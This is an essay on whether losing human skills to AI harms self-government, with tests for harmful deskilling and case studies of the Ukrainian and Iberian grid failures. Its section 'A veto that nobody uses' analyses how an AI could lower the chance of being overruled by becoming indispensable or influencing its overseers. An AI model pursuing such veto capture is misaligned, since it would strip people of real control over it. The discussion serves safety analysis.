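Virtual control is the most interesting of the three here because people could lose it without any visible change. An editor who lets an article through has approved it only if she would have noticed a problem. If claimants have stopped appealing against the ministry's decisions, its records would look the same whether the claimants were content or nobody was left who could recognise a bad decision.

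Pettit doesn't expect everyone to be an expert. He argues that handing some decisions to independent bodies can make a country more democratic. Politicians who draw their own electoral boundaries will favour themselves, so an electoral commission at arm's length from parliament will probably serve the public better. He would presumably allow an AI to take some decisions too, as long as parliament kept ultimate control and the decisions rested on reasons that the public shared. But somebody has to notice when a decision goes wrong and explain the objection in terms that others accept as relevant, and a court, tribunal or ombudsman must be able to assess that objection.

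Pettit also insists that the bodies that hear objections should be separate from those that made the decision. A tribunal that relied on the ministry's own AI would be legally separate but might have no judgement of its own. Rost describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court handled a milder version of this problem in 2016. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, but not to let the program determine a sentence. Judges can follow that rule only while they can still reach a view of their own.

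### Accepting the laws and taking part

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that a right to object is not enough either. She opposes any arrangement in which citizens "blindly defer" to people whose decisions they can't control. One example she criticizes is the minipublic, a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and recommend a policy. In a 2015 paper she argues that if the wider public debates the recommendation, the minipublic has saved it no work. If the recommendation goes straight into policy, the public has had no chance to consider the reasons for it. Lafont thinks a community can't be made better than its members, and that they have to change one another's minds.

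The same objection would apply to an AI that made excellent laws for a public that hadn't discussed them. By Lafont's standard, claimants and taxpayers in general, and not just a few advocates and judges, would have to understand the benefit rule. They would have to be able to discuss its purpose and give one another reasons for keeping or changing it.

Lafont's requirement is demanding. Commenters on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, reply that people can reasonably trust a process if they know how it works and like its results. One of them points out that most legislation never gets a wide public debate, even when it matters as much as a trade treaty. For most laws, it seems more realistic to require, as Prijić-Samaržija does, that citizens have some evidence that the procedure is reliable. Lafont's requirement might still be right for the few laws that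 affect everyone's basic rights.

The most demanding answer is that self-government consists of taking part in public life. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), imagined a well-meaning despot with superhuman abilities who managed all of a nation's affairs. Mill thought the despot's subjects would become passive, because people develop their minds and their concern for others partly by doing public work, such as serving on a jury. John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), argued that people discover what interests they share by discussing them. On this view, judging and arguing are constitutive skills, meaning that using them is part of what makes self-government valuable and not only a means to good results. A machine that did all the judging, however well, would therefore remove what people valued.

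This view allows the least deskilling, because a few skilled people can't take part on everyone else's behalf. But Mill and Dewey don't make clear how much participation is enough. Most citizens of present democracies do little beyond voting, so a strict version of the view would imply that they barely govern themselves. The view also doesn't rule out help from machines. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), for instance, would let AI help citizens find information and put their views into words, but not take over "the responsibilities that define citizenship".

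### Would a benevolent AI remove the need?

People might need none of these competences if a benevolent AI governed them well. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide to the problem for people choosing careers, treats the loss of human control as potentially very important. But it accepts that some versions of that loss could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It also lists the objection that such a future might be as good as the alternatives, or nearly so.

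There is a good case for deferring to AI on public decisions. Most people already have no say in setting interest rates and don't feel oppressed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, says that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning as long as they can assess its record. If we praise democracy for preventing famines, as Christiano does, we ought to be impressed by an AI that prevented more. People who were healthy, secure and free to spend their days as they liked might reasonably ask what they lacked.

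They can also point out that groups have lost power before without coming to much harm. Many European aristocrats stayed rich through the industrial revolution while their class lost control of government, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and kept a share of it as citizens, whereas a public that had handed everything over to AI would have no share.

Rost replies that people must be able to check that the AI is benevolent. To judge it by results, they need a standard of their own and a way to tell when the AI falls short of it. If the AI understands better than any human how the statistics relate to what people value, they may have to ask it whether they are using the right statistics. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to hand over power. But if we assume that the AI is benevolent, the checkers will never find anything wrong.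 Even without that assumption, the argument only supports keeping some people skilled enough to check the AI, rather than the whole public.

The reply from conflicting values is harder to escape, because it applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. People disagree about what is good for them and about whose good should come first. Even a perfectly kind AI would have to decide how much to tax some people to pay benefits to others, and because kindness alone can't settle that, the decision would depend on somebody's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI coerces people by enforcing norms they reject, the main coercer is whoever chose the norms. An AI could poll everyone and find a compromise, but people would still need views worth polling and some way of deciding whether the compromise was fair. This is a reason for people to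 stay able to think and argue about public aims, but not to keep technical skills such as running a power station.

Pettit replies that people with a kind master are still not free, because freedom requires that nobody have the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses it. Krook made a similar point with the happy slave, and *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that even a slave whose master never interferes will try to please him, because the slave knows what the master could do. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. He also cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better entitles someone to give orders.

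The strength of this argument depends on whether unused power makes people unfree, and not all philosophers think it does. If it does, people with a legal right to overrule the AI would be as exposed as the slave if nobody knew how to exercise that right.

### A veto that nobody uses

In the cruise-ship argument, Russell hoped that a machine that served people's interests might refuse to let them become helpless. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose an AI would achieve some amount *X* of its goal if nobody ever overruled it. If people overrule it with probability *v*, and doing so reduces that amount by *L* on average, the AI can expect to achieve only *X* − *vL*. For a very wide range of goals, then, an AI achieves more when people are less likely to overrule it.

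An AI whose goal is human welfare would have no welfare to promote without humans, so it can't solve this problem by getting rid of them. But it can make itself indispensable or influence the people who might overrule it. Either would lower *v* while leaving everyone alive and comfortable, with a legal veto that nobody would use.

An AI that cares about welfare should count any harm to its overseers against a plan to influence them. But Clark points out that a few people usually hold the veto on behalf of many. Suppose a thousand regulators oversee an AI that serves eight billion equally happy people. Even if the AI reduced the regulators' welfare to zero, total welfare would fall by only one part in eight million, and a slightly larger total gain for everybody else would outweigh that loss.

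*The Veto Variable* also distinguishes trust from capture. People who stop overruling an AI because they can see clearly that it behaves well still have their veto and are choosing not to use it. The AI has captured the veto if they stop because it has distorted what they know or weakened their ability to act together. Competence matters because people who can no longer evaluate the AI can't give it informed trust. By Clark's test, any drop in their willingness to overrule it then counts as capture, even if the AI has never deceived them.

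The argument has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure of its goal and wants people to correct it, the kind Russell proposes. It also doesn't apply if the AI expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, or if its idea of welfare gives enough weight to everyone's control over how they are governed. And if people were unlikely to overrule the AI anyway, it would gain too little to justify the effort. Clark has shown that an incentive exists under certain assumptions, but hasn't shown that any AI will act on it.

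Still, Clark's assumption that the AI sees no value in being corrected does fit the benevolent AI. A perfect AI would be right about this, though the same view would be arrogant in a system that made mistakes. We can avoid the problem by defining benevolence to include a concern for people's self-government. But then we have already granted that self-government matters for more than the comfort it brings, which the contented passenger denied.

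### Competence without influence

People could stay highly skilled and still lose influence over their government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices, obey laws voluntarily and serve in the army. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work and policed the streets, and taxes on AI profits funded the state, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them.

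Competition between firms and between states would be enough to cause this, even if no machine schemed. Life might improve for a while, with less crime, less corruption and better public services. Elections could continue, but officials would have less and less reason to care about the results.

Teaching people more skills would not fix this. Citizens who could audit a budget and explain every clause of the benefit rule would still have little leverage over a state that needed nothing from them. And Christiano's voters have had real influence without knowing much. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that laws and official decisions may become too complicated for people to follow, but that is a smaller part of their argument. Their main remedies are meant to protect people's influence, for example by taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI may decide, and making democratic processes faster and more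 representative.

People need competence to use the influence they have and perhaps to regain what they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Knowing how to run a tribunal or write a budget is one of those means. Even if they got the chance to take back some of the work, people who had lost such skills might first have to learn them from the AI.

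## Proposed tests for telling harmless loss from harmful loss

A ministry deciding which staff training courses to cut needs a rule it can apply to one skill at a time, before theorists agree on what democracy requires. Several such rules exist, each based on a different question: what the skill was for, what people learned by practising it, how fast they could get it back, or what a citizen has to be able to do.

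### Backups and daily practices

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, sorts lost skills by the part they played in people's lives. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (The Atlantic, October 2025), he argues that most losses are benign. Some skills disappear with their equipment, as Morse code did with the telegraph. Others were drudgery, like scrubbing laundry by hand. Losing a skill can even open a job to more people. In the 1970s, the Greek men at a Boston bakery judged the bread by eye and nose, and burned their arms on the ovens. By the 1990s, a more varied group of men and women ran the bakery from a touch screen, for lower wages.

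Erosive de-skilling is worse because people rely on a tool until their basic abilities waste away, and they get nothing in return. A society can lose its reserve skills this way, which are rarely needed but essential when the usual system fails. For example, a pilot who has watched an autopilot for thousands of hours may freeze when it cuts out. Appiah thinks it is often enough for a few people to keep such skills, and he suggests regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine.

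He worries most about constitutive de-skilling, the loss of judgement, imagination, empathy and a sense of proportion. These "aren't backups; they're daily practices", so a society cannot rely on a few specialists to preserve them.

The test generally has three outcomes. If nothing depends on a skill any more, it can be lost. If people need it only when something breaks, a few of them should stay in practice. If using the skill is part of what makes an activity worth having, everyone who takes part has to keep using it.

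The rule is clearer than the definitions behind it. Appiah defines erosive losses as having no compensating gain, but autopilots have presumably brought large gains, and the pilot still freezes. Losing her skill is dangerous because passengers may one day need it, whatever they gained in the meantime. His definition of constitutive skills, as the capacities that make us human, is also too broad to help a ministry. Judging bread by eye was part of being a baker, and the workers at the touch screen knew they weren't really bakers, but a people can stop baking and still govern itself. A narrower definition would count a skill as constitutive only if people would no longer be governing themselves once somebody else exercised it for them.

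### What the exercise was for

Yao thinks people move too quickly from "nobody needs to do this" to "nobody needs to learn this". He separates three claims. Task obsolescence means that most people no longer have to do a job, such as grinding grain. Skill obsolescence means that a technique is no longer worth teaching widely, though specialists may keep it and others may need enough of it to catch mistakes. A doctor who never works out a risk score by hand should still notice an implausible one. Formative obsolescence, a much stronger claim, means that the practice through which people acquired an ability no longer matters, because a machine can supply the result.

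Whether the stronger claim is true depends on how the practice benefited the people who did it. For example, officials who worked through disability claims by hand got payments made, but they also saw the unusual cases that explain why a rule has exceptions.

The danger Yao has in mind is capacity dissolution, in which delegated work goes on while people lose the ability to explain, contest or revise it. This can happen even if specialists keep their skills, the system performs well and claimants have a formal right of appeal. Each person in the chain may assume that somebody else still understands the decision. He names five capacities that keep delegated work answerable, which would look like this at the ministry:

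- End-setting: somebody can ask whether the benefit should mainly prevent poverty or mainly reward work, and can change the answer.
- Reason-giving: officials can connect a decision to considerations that a claimant can test. A printed list of factors isn't enough.
- Contestability: claimants have the knowledge and standing to ask who bears the cost of a rule, what data it uses and what remedy they can get.
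- Refusal and revision: the ministry can stop using the software and rebuild the process. Claimants can ask for a human decision without waiting months for their money.
- Participation: people still have occasions, such as public hearings, to practise judgement in front of others who can answer back.

He chose these five because each covers a different point in handing work over, from deciding what the work is for to taking it back. He proposes them as a minimum, not as a validated scale.

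The rule applies when a system affects something important, people treat its output as evidence that a person or institution has used judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or seek a change. It covers a refusal of benefits but not autocomplete in a casual message. When the rule applies, the institution should ask what people will stop learning if the system works. If they will stop learning one of the five capacities, the institution should redesign the work, perhaps by having staff handle some cases manually. Otherwise it can drop the routine.

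This rule identifies the ministry's problem well. But the contented passenger on Russell's ship would deny needing a way to get reasons, so the rule wouldn't apply to him. Yao would reply that a decision needs legitimacy as well as accuracy, and that even a correct decision is illegitimate if the people affected had no say in the goal and can't challenge the rule behind the decision. That is a claim about political authority, so measuring people's skills won't settle it.

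### Relearning in time

Recoverability is a more mechanical test. Losing a skill is harmless if people can relearn it, once they need it, before going without it causes serious harm.

Suppose officials could relearn how to calculate payments in six weeks, and the ministry could manage for three months on rough estimates and emergency grants. The ministry could let the skill go, because it would have about seven weeks to spare. But if it takes three years to train someone to restart a power grid, and people start to die after three days without electricity, relearning would take 365 times as long as the time available.

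People don't always notice straight away that they need a skill. If the ministry sent out bad estimates for two months before anyone realised, it would need about 15 weeks in total but have only 13. A better rule is therefore *D* + *R* < *T*, where *D* is the time it takes to notice the need. For an income rule that nobody can explain, *D* could be decades, because the payments never go wrong.

The time one person takes to relearn a skill can also be misleading, because a whole ministry can take much longer. Suppose the ministry needs 200 trained officials, only one retired official can still teach, and each class holds ten people. Teaching alone, she would need twenty classes of six weeks each, or more than two years. If every graduate began teaching at once, there would be 11 trained people after six weeks and 121 after twelve, but the ministry would not have enough until week eighteen,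 which is still five weeks too late.

Newly trained teachers may also be worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model in which novices pick up less tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by working beside an expert, and then become poorer mentors themselves. *R* would then grow from one generation to the next. The model can also produce the opposite result if automation lets the best experts oversee many more projects, since more novices may then learn from them.

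People relearn things faster than they learned them the first time (LearnLab, *Savings in re-learning*). This helps officials who used to calculate payments, but not recruits who never did. Experiments on relearning also tend to cover much shorter periods than the losses at issue here. Arthur et al. (2025) gave 81 people five hours of training on a complex computer simulation and brought them back for a two-hour session after an average of 73 days. Testing how well a profession relearns a skill after twenty years without practice would take twenty years. Even in short tests, people practise as they go, so *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test.

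Models can cover longer periods, but only with assumed rates of forgetting and relearning. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes a population that can use AI or rely on its own skill. The rate of forgetting determines how easily people become dependent on AI, and the rate of relearning determines whether they can return to using their own skill. Experts in the model adopt AI once its benefit exceeds 1. They go back only if the benefit falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast.

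*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model, in which recovery takes 28 units of time when people keep a fair amount of their capacity to relearn, and 78 when an institution has lost almost all of it. The units don't correspond to weeks or years, so the difference matters more than either figure. In practice, the model supports keeping training programmes, written records and apprenticeships going. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that switching off an AI system does not bring back the staff, tacit knowledge or confidence it displaced. *R* therefore has to include the time it takes to find people to train.

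A benevolent AI that never fails creates a bigger difficulty for this test, because *T* then has no limit and every loss passes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes breaks down. If the workers can't leave for another employer, the firm keeps them involved only because it may need them when the AI fails. They would have "nothing to stay ready for" if the AI never failed.

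Singh and colleagues find that firms have another reason to keep people skilled when workers can change jobs, because workers prefer employers who build their skills. This might preserve many engineering skills, but it won't preserve knowledge of one ministry's income rule, since hardly any other employer would pay for it.

Even if the public decided to take the work back, officials could relearn it at their own pace while the AI kept paying claimants. So recoverability is a good test for reserve skills, but it is almost no help in judging the loss to the passengers on Russell's ship.

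### What an equal citizen needs

Philosophers of education have long asked the related question of how much schooling a democracy owes every child. Amy Gutmann's answer in *Democratic Education* (1987) is what she calls the democratic threshold principle, which Hauptli (2026) quotes in *Supplement for Sixth Class*, a set of teaching notes on the book. It allows some children to get a better education than others as long as every child learns enough to take an effective part in democratic politics. Above that level, a democracy may decide how much more education to pay for.

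Gutmann thinks being able to earn a living is too low a standard. When she wrote, 90 per cent of American seventeen-year-olds could read and describe a job advertisement, but fewer than 60 per cent could understand a short passage about the role of the Supreme Court. Someone could therefore be employable but unable to follow the arguments that would shape her future. But she also refuses to turn the standard into a checklist, because many capable citizens would fail any demanding list, and adults who can't read may still be well informed and politically active.

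*Fair Opportunity in Education* (Anderson 2007) describes a similar shift in American school policy, from giving all children equal resources to bringing every child up to an adequate level. In Anderson's wider theory of equality, people are entitled to the abilities they need to stand as equals in politics, at work and in public places. Skill at cards, for example, isn't included, because people who play badly can still be equals. The entitlement lasts a lifetime, so bringing every child up to the threshold at school isn't enough if adults fall below it after thirty years of leaving everything to AI.

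By this test, a loss is harmful if it leaves someone unable to take part in public life as an equal. It sets a limit on loss without requiring everyone to be an expert. But it has some awkward consequences:

- Ability may not be enough. Sherry, in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of Gutmann's book, says its central theme is how to produce citizens with both the ability and the motivation to take part. People who could follow a debate about benefits but never bothered to would pass a test of ability alone.
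- Governments can't do much for adults who fall below the line. Gutmann would make schooling compulsory for children but not for adults, because a democracy has to treat adults as sovereign citizens. It could offer them classes but not make them attend.
- Inequality above the threshold may still matter. Anderson notes that education is partly a competition, in which one person's gain in qualifications is another's loss of prospects. Swift and Brighouse defend equality as one principle of educational justice among others. The same worry applies to influence. If AI made ministers' advisers much better at shaping benefit rules while claimants stayed just above the threshold, no claimant would have fallen below it, but their relative position would be worse.

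Under a rival approach, whether losing a skill is harmful depends on who chose the loss. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, takes this approach from Harry Braverman, who wrote in the 1970s about managers deskilling workers. For Belshaw, losing a skill is fine if you choose to lose it and it no longer has any value to you. This is a sensible way to judge whether an employer has wronged a worker, but it works badly for a whole public, because in Russell's commons problem people freely give up skills that are worth little to each of them. Gutmann's version is better because she leaves decisions above the threshold to democratic institutions. A parliament could vote to stop training people in some skill, but it would at least have to discuss the decision first.

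### Six skills, four verdicts

The table applies the four tests to six skills. It is this report's own illustration, and the relearning times in it are rough guesses.

| Skill | Appiah | Yao | Recoverability | Democratic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Harmless | Harmless if people can still spot an absurd figure | Harmless: weeks to relearn, months to spare | Harmless above a basic sense of number |
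| Celestial navigation | Keep a few people in practice | Harmless: most people no longer need to do it | Harmful if a ship may need it within hours | Harmless |
| Drafting a statute | Unclear: partly drudgery, partly judgement | Harmful if nobody can explain or revise the text | Harmful: years to train, months to spare | Harmless for most citizens |
| Restarting a power grid | Keep a few people in practice | Harmful if there is nothing to fall back on | Harmful: years to train, days to spare | Harmless for most citizens |
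| Weighing a contested forecast | Harmful | Harmful | Unclear: no obvious deadline | Harmful |
| Chairing a dispute between neighbours | Harmful | Harmful if people lose the occasions to practise | Harmless: weeks to learn, and most disputes can wait | Unclear |

The tests come closest to agreeing about mental arithmetic. The threshold test fails badly on the power grid, because it doesn't cover skills that only some people must have but everyone depends on. Citizens can vote, argue and appeal without knowing how to restart a grid, so not knowing puts none of them below the threshold. But if nobody knew how, the whole country could go without power for the winter.

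Yao and Appiah probably don't disagree about navigation. Yao lists steering by the stars among tasks that most people have dropped, while Appiah wants a few sailors to keep it up. However, a navy that applied the test of the five capacities mechanically might close its navigation course, because navigators don't have to justify the position of a star to anyone. Yao says elsewhere that people must be able to fall back when dependence becomes dangerous. That requirement would justify keeping the course, and it would also apply to the power grid.

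Drafting statutes is a harder case. AI can take over the tedious work of making a bill's definitions consistent without much loss. But drafting also exposes choices that nobody has made yet. Someone defining "income" for a benefit law, for example, soon finds that the minister hasn't decided whether a partner's wages count. If the AI refers that question to the minister, little changes. If it picks the most reasonable answer itself, a choice about other people's money enters the law without any person having made it. So whether losing drafting skill is harmful depends on whether the AI refers such choices to the minister, and on whether someone in the ministry would notice if it didn't.

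The recoverability test is least useful for the contested forecast. Everyone in a blackout knows they need an engineer, but people who can't weigh a forecast of a tax's effects may never find out that they needed that skill, so *D* has no obvious limit.

People disagree about the neighbours' hedge dispute because they hold different values, so more facts about skills wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Most people could probably learn to chair a meeting about a hedge in a few weekends, and the dispute can wait that long, which suggests that losing the skill is harmless. If self-government matters only for its results, we should accept that conclusion and let AI settle the dispute. People who agree with Dewey that citizens discover their common interests by talking will think the neighbours have lost something even if the hedge gets cut.

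### Is this only nostalgia?

People are attached to the skills they worked hard to learn, and they could use any of these tests to justify that attachment. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually welcome tools that take over mental work and worry about them at the same time. Appiah traces the worry back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king rejects writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful. The king was partly right. Poets in oral cultures memorized whole epics, and writing made that unnecessary. But it also made law, history and science possible on a scale nobody could have predicted. An honest adviser might well have classed memory as a constitutive skill and told the king to refuse writing.

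Keeping old skills also has a drawback. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If that is right, officials who have to calculate payments by hand may have less judgement left for the cases that need it.

Yao accepts that preserving skills can become a defence of bad old routines. Making students do every step unaided, for example, can penalise those who are disabled or who work in a second language. He says AI should remove a burden that gives people no real chance to exercise an important ability. *Position* argues that the history of writing and calculators may be a poor guide, because those technologies left people responsible for interpreting and checking the results, while AI can take over the checking as well.

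Both replies are reasonable, but they allow special pleading, because anyone fond of a routine can say that it forms judgement. Requiring them to write the claim down would help. Yao proposes a short "capacity impact statement" that records what is changing, which ability the old practice formed or showed, who needs that ability, how the new arrangement keeps it in use, and what visible sign would prompt a repair. If defenders of hand calculation can't say who needs the skill, they are probably defending it out of attachment. Recoverability is the hardest test to manipulate, because it requires two lengths of time that other people can dispute.

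### Lessons on demand

If a benevolent AI could teach any skill whenever people wanted it, perhaps no loss would be permanent. A randomised trial in a Harvard physics course, described by Appiah, provides some evidence for this. Half the students had an active class with a skilled instructor and the other half used a custom-built AI tutor, then the groups swapped. Both times, the students with the tutor learned more in less time. An AI could also teach all 200 of the ministry's officials at once, which would cut the eighteen weeks in the earlier example to six. Many losses that would be dangerous today could then become harmless, and the tests should reflect that.

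But six weeks of lessons would come too late to help in a three-day blackout. The physics students also had a reason to learn, because they faced supervised exams. People who never had a skill may not realise they need lessons. Belshaw says that AI usually impresses people most outside their own field, where they are least able to judge it.

Learning some skills also requires other people. An AI can play an angry neighbour, and this may be good practice. But Yao thinks that people learn to make and answer claims by doing so in front of others who share the consequences, and he fears that simulations will replace those settings. He distinguishes AI used as a scaffold, which helps someone start to exercise judgement, from AI used as a replacement, which supplies the answer and removes the occasion for judgement. The same program can be used either way. For constitutive skills, the offer of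 lessons does not make the loss harmless, because someone who could learn to weigh public questions but never does is not taking part in deciding them.

### Experts who keep the skill for everyone

Appiah says that reserve skills often just need to "exist somewhere in the system". He borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech but could still talk about elms because botanists can tell them apart. Modern life depends on this kind of arrangement, but a test that requires only that a skill exist somewhere could pass a society that ought to fail. Suppose four officials in the ministry still understand the income rule, but none of the claimants can reach them. The society would pass this test, and it would also pass the recoverability test, since the four could train others.

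For some skills that would be fine, since an engineer who restarts the grid restores power even to people who have never heard of her. But claimants who think a rule is unfair need a reason they can examine themselves, and the four officials can't do that for them. By Gutmann's standard those claimants are below the threshold, at least on the matter that affects them most. Yao wants a "usable chain of understanding", in which a claimant has the standing to ask a question and somebody can connect it to reasons, exceptions and remedies.

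The number of experts needed depends on how many people ask. Suppose the ministry pays 200,000 claimants and 1 per cent of them ask for an explanation each year. Each of the four officials then has 500 cases a year, or about two every working day. If 10 per cent ask, each official has 5,000 cases, or more than 20 a day, and most people who ask will get a form letter.

AI could make the small group workable again by explaining the rule to all 20,000 people who asked, so that the four officials dealt only with those who objected to the explanation. If one in twenty objected, each official would have 250 cases a year, about one a day. Claimants could get reasons and reach a person able to act on their objections, and nobody else in the ministry would have to understand the rule. But this works only if the officials sometimes disagree with the AI. Clearing cases quickly wouldn't show that they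 do, because officials who approved whatever the AI told them would be even faster.

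## Understanding and running critical infrastructure

Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid, and parliament has a legal right to switch the AI off. If nobody else can run the grid, switching the AI off will cause a blackout, and water and card payments will soon fail too. Members of parliament know this, so they will probably never vote to do it, whatever they think of the AI.

Keeping the power on is engineering work, but a people that can't do it without the AI can't credibly refuse, pause or replace the AI. Parliament may want to overrule the AI for reasons other than safety or technical error. In a winter shortage, for example, it may disagree with the AI about whether factories or homes should lose power first. Clark argued that an AI can make a veto less likely by becoming indispensable. An AI that runs the grid could become indispensable without trying to, just by doing the job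 well for thirty years.

### The Model T objection

Appiah recalls that owning a Model T Ford meant being a part-time mechanic, able to patch tubes and set the ignition timing by ear. Modern cars rarely need this work, and few drivers miss it. If an AI ran the grid reliably and for the public's good, knowing how to restart it by hand might be just as unnecessary. Such an AI would presumably also follow parliament's orders about factories and homes. If parliament wanted human operators back, the AI could train them and hand the grid over to them one region at a time.

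A country with two independent AI systems, each able to run the grid, could stop using one without employing any human operators, just as a driver who can't mend her car can go to another garage or buy another car. But a flaw common to both systems would leave the country without a working system, and somebody would still have to judge whether the switch was safe. People who want to pause an AI because they no longer trust it also can't rely on a handover that needs its help.

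No operator is perfectly reliable, either. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, warns that "bad things can and do happen" even when operators follow good practice. An AI might handle most of those events better than people would, but some could disable the AI itself. It needs electricity and working communications to restart the grid, and both depend on the grid. People can safely lose the skills to run the grid by hand only if the AI never fails and always obeys.

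### Three levels of competence

"Knowing how to run the grid" can mean three different abilities, and different people need them.

- Operating by hand means keeping the system going, or restarting it, without the usual automation. Control-room staff and field crews need this, perhaps a few hundred people in a medium-sized country.
- Diagnosing and repairing means finding out why the system failed and fixing it. The grid company's engineers need this. So do some engineers who work for somebody else, because the company may prefer an explanation that clears it of blame.
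- Understanding the system well enough to decide policy means knowing what a choice will cost and what it puts at risk. Ministers, legislators, regulators and specialist journalists need this. Most other citizens need only the main trade-offs, such as how much more they would pay for fewer blackouts.

Operating infrastructure by hand, diagnosing its faults and deciding how much reliability is worth are separate abilities, and a country could keep one while losing the other two. A field crew can close a circuit breaker without knowing why it opened, and a minister may understand exactly what spare capacity costs without being able to work in a substation. The case for keeping each ability is also different. A second AI might take over from the first in the control room, but it couldn't decide on the public's behalf how much reliability is worth.

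### Closing the breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs the attack. The attackers had apparently been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They took over the operators' control screens and used them to open breakers at at least 27 substations.

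The attackers also tried to make recovery difficult. They wiped workstations and servers, and they corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely even if their computers were restored. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. At one or more of the companies, they reconfigured the backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose electricity too.

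Staff then drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. In an earlier post on the attack, SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. It praised the crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

This is the clearest case of manual skills rescuing the public from a failed control system, but it was a fairly easy test because the attack hit regional distribution and left the national grid working. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the country's power system as low. The recovery was also incomplete, as the companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later, according to a US government report that SANS and E-ISAC cite.

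Automation had also helped the attackers. SANS and E-ISAC think the three companies were attractive targets because someone could open breakers at many of their substations remotely. The recovery depended on breakers that crews could still operate by hand on site, and on having enough crews to reach them. A company could lose both by buying equipment with no manual mode and cutting its field staff, even if the remaining staff kept all their skills.

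### Restarting Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The grid collapsed completely 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation, according to the chronology that ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, published eleven days later. Nobody could have stopped it by hand in that time.

Relying on people contributed to the collapse of Spain's grid. The grid failed because its voltage rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff had to decide to switch each one on. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected a minute before the collapse, and that staff could not connect the rest in time. A benevolent AI, or even a simple automatic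 switch, would probably have done better.

Operators had the hours they needed for the restart. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, but a few can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these stations to power small islands of the network and then join the islands together. In Spain, a line from France was live again after 11 minutes and one from Morocco after 31, and several hydroelectric plants had begun black starts within an hour.

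Recovery was harder for Portugal, whose only land neighbour had also lost power. Its two plants capable of a black start succeeded only after failed attempts, one at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the recovery. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, though the Spanish government's inquiry covers the return of supply until 14:36 that afternoon.

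ENTSO-E's chronology does not explain the failed starts, and the staff may have had nothing to do with them. But for nearly four hours Portugal was largely unable to use the black-start capability it was supposed to have. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the final report's lessons include compulsory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to the equipment. France and Morocco also helped by sending power, which they could not have done if one AI had run all three countries' grids and failed everywhere at once.

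### Finding the cause and deciding what to do

Explaining the blackout took far longer than ending it. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators across Europe needed almost eleven months to conclude that several factors had combined to cause it. Spain allowed higher voltages than Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Some conventional power stations had not controlled voltage as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for this. Many solar and wind plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage.

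Spain's grid company had reported much sooner, and pointed out that its daily calculations always assumed that generators would meet their legal obligations (Red Eléctrica, 2025). That may well be true, but it draws attention to the generators and away from reactors that somebody had to switch by hand. The panel's leaders came from grid companies in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. Europe could find such people because each country still employs its own engineers. If AI ran every grid, there might be nobody able to explain a failure except the AI that had been in charge.

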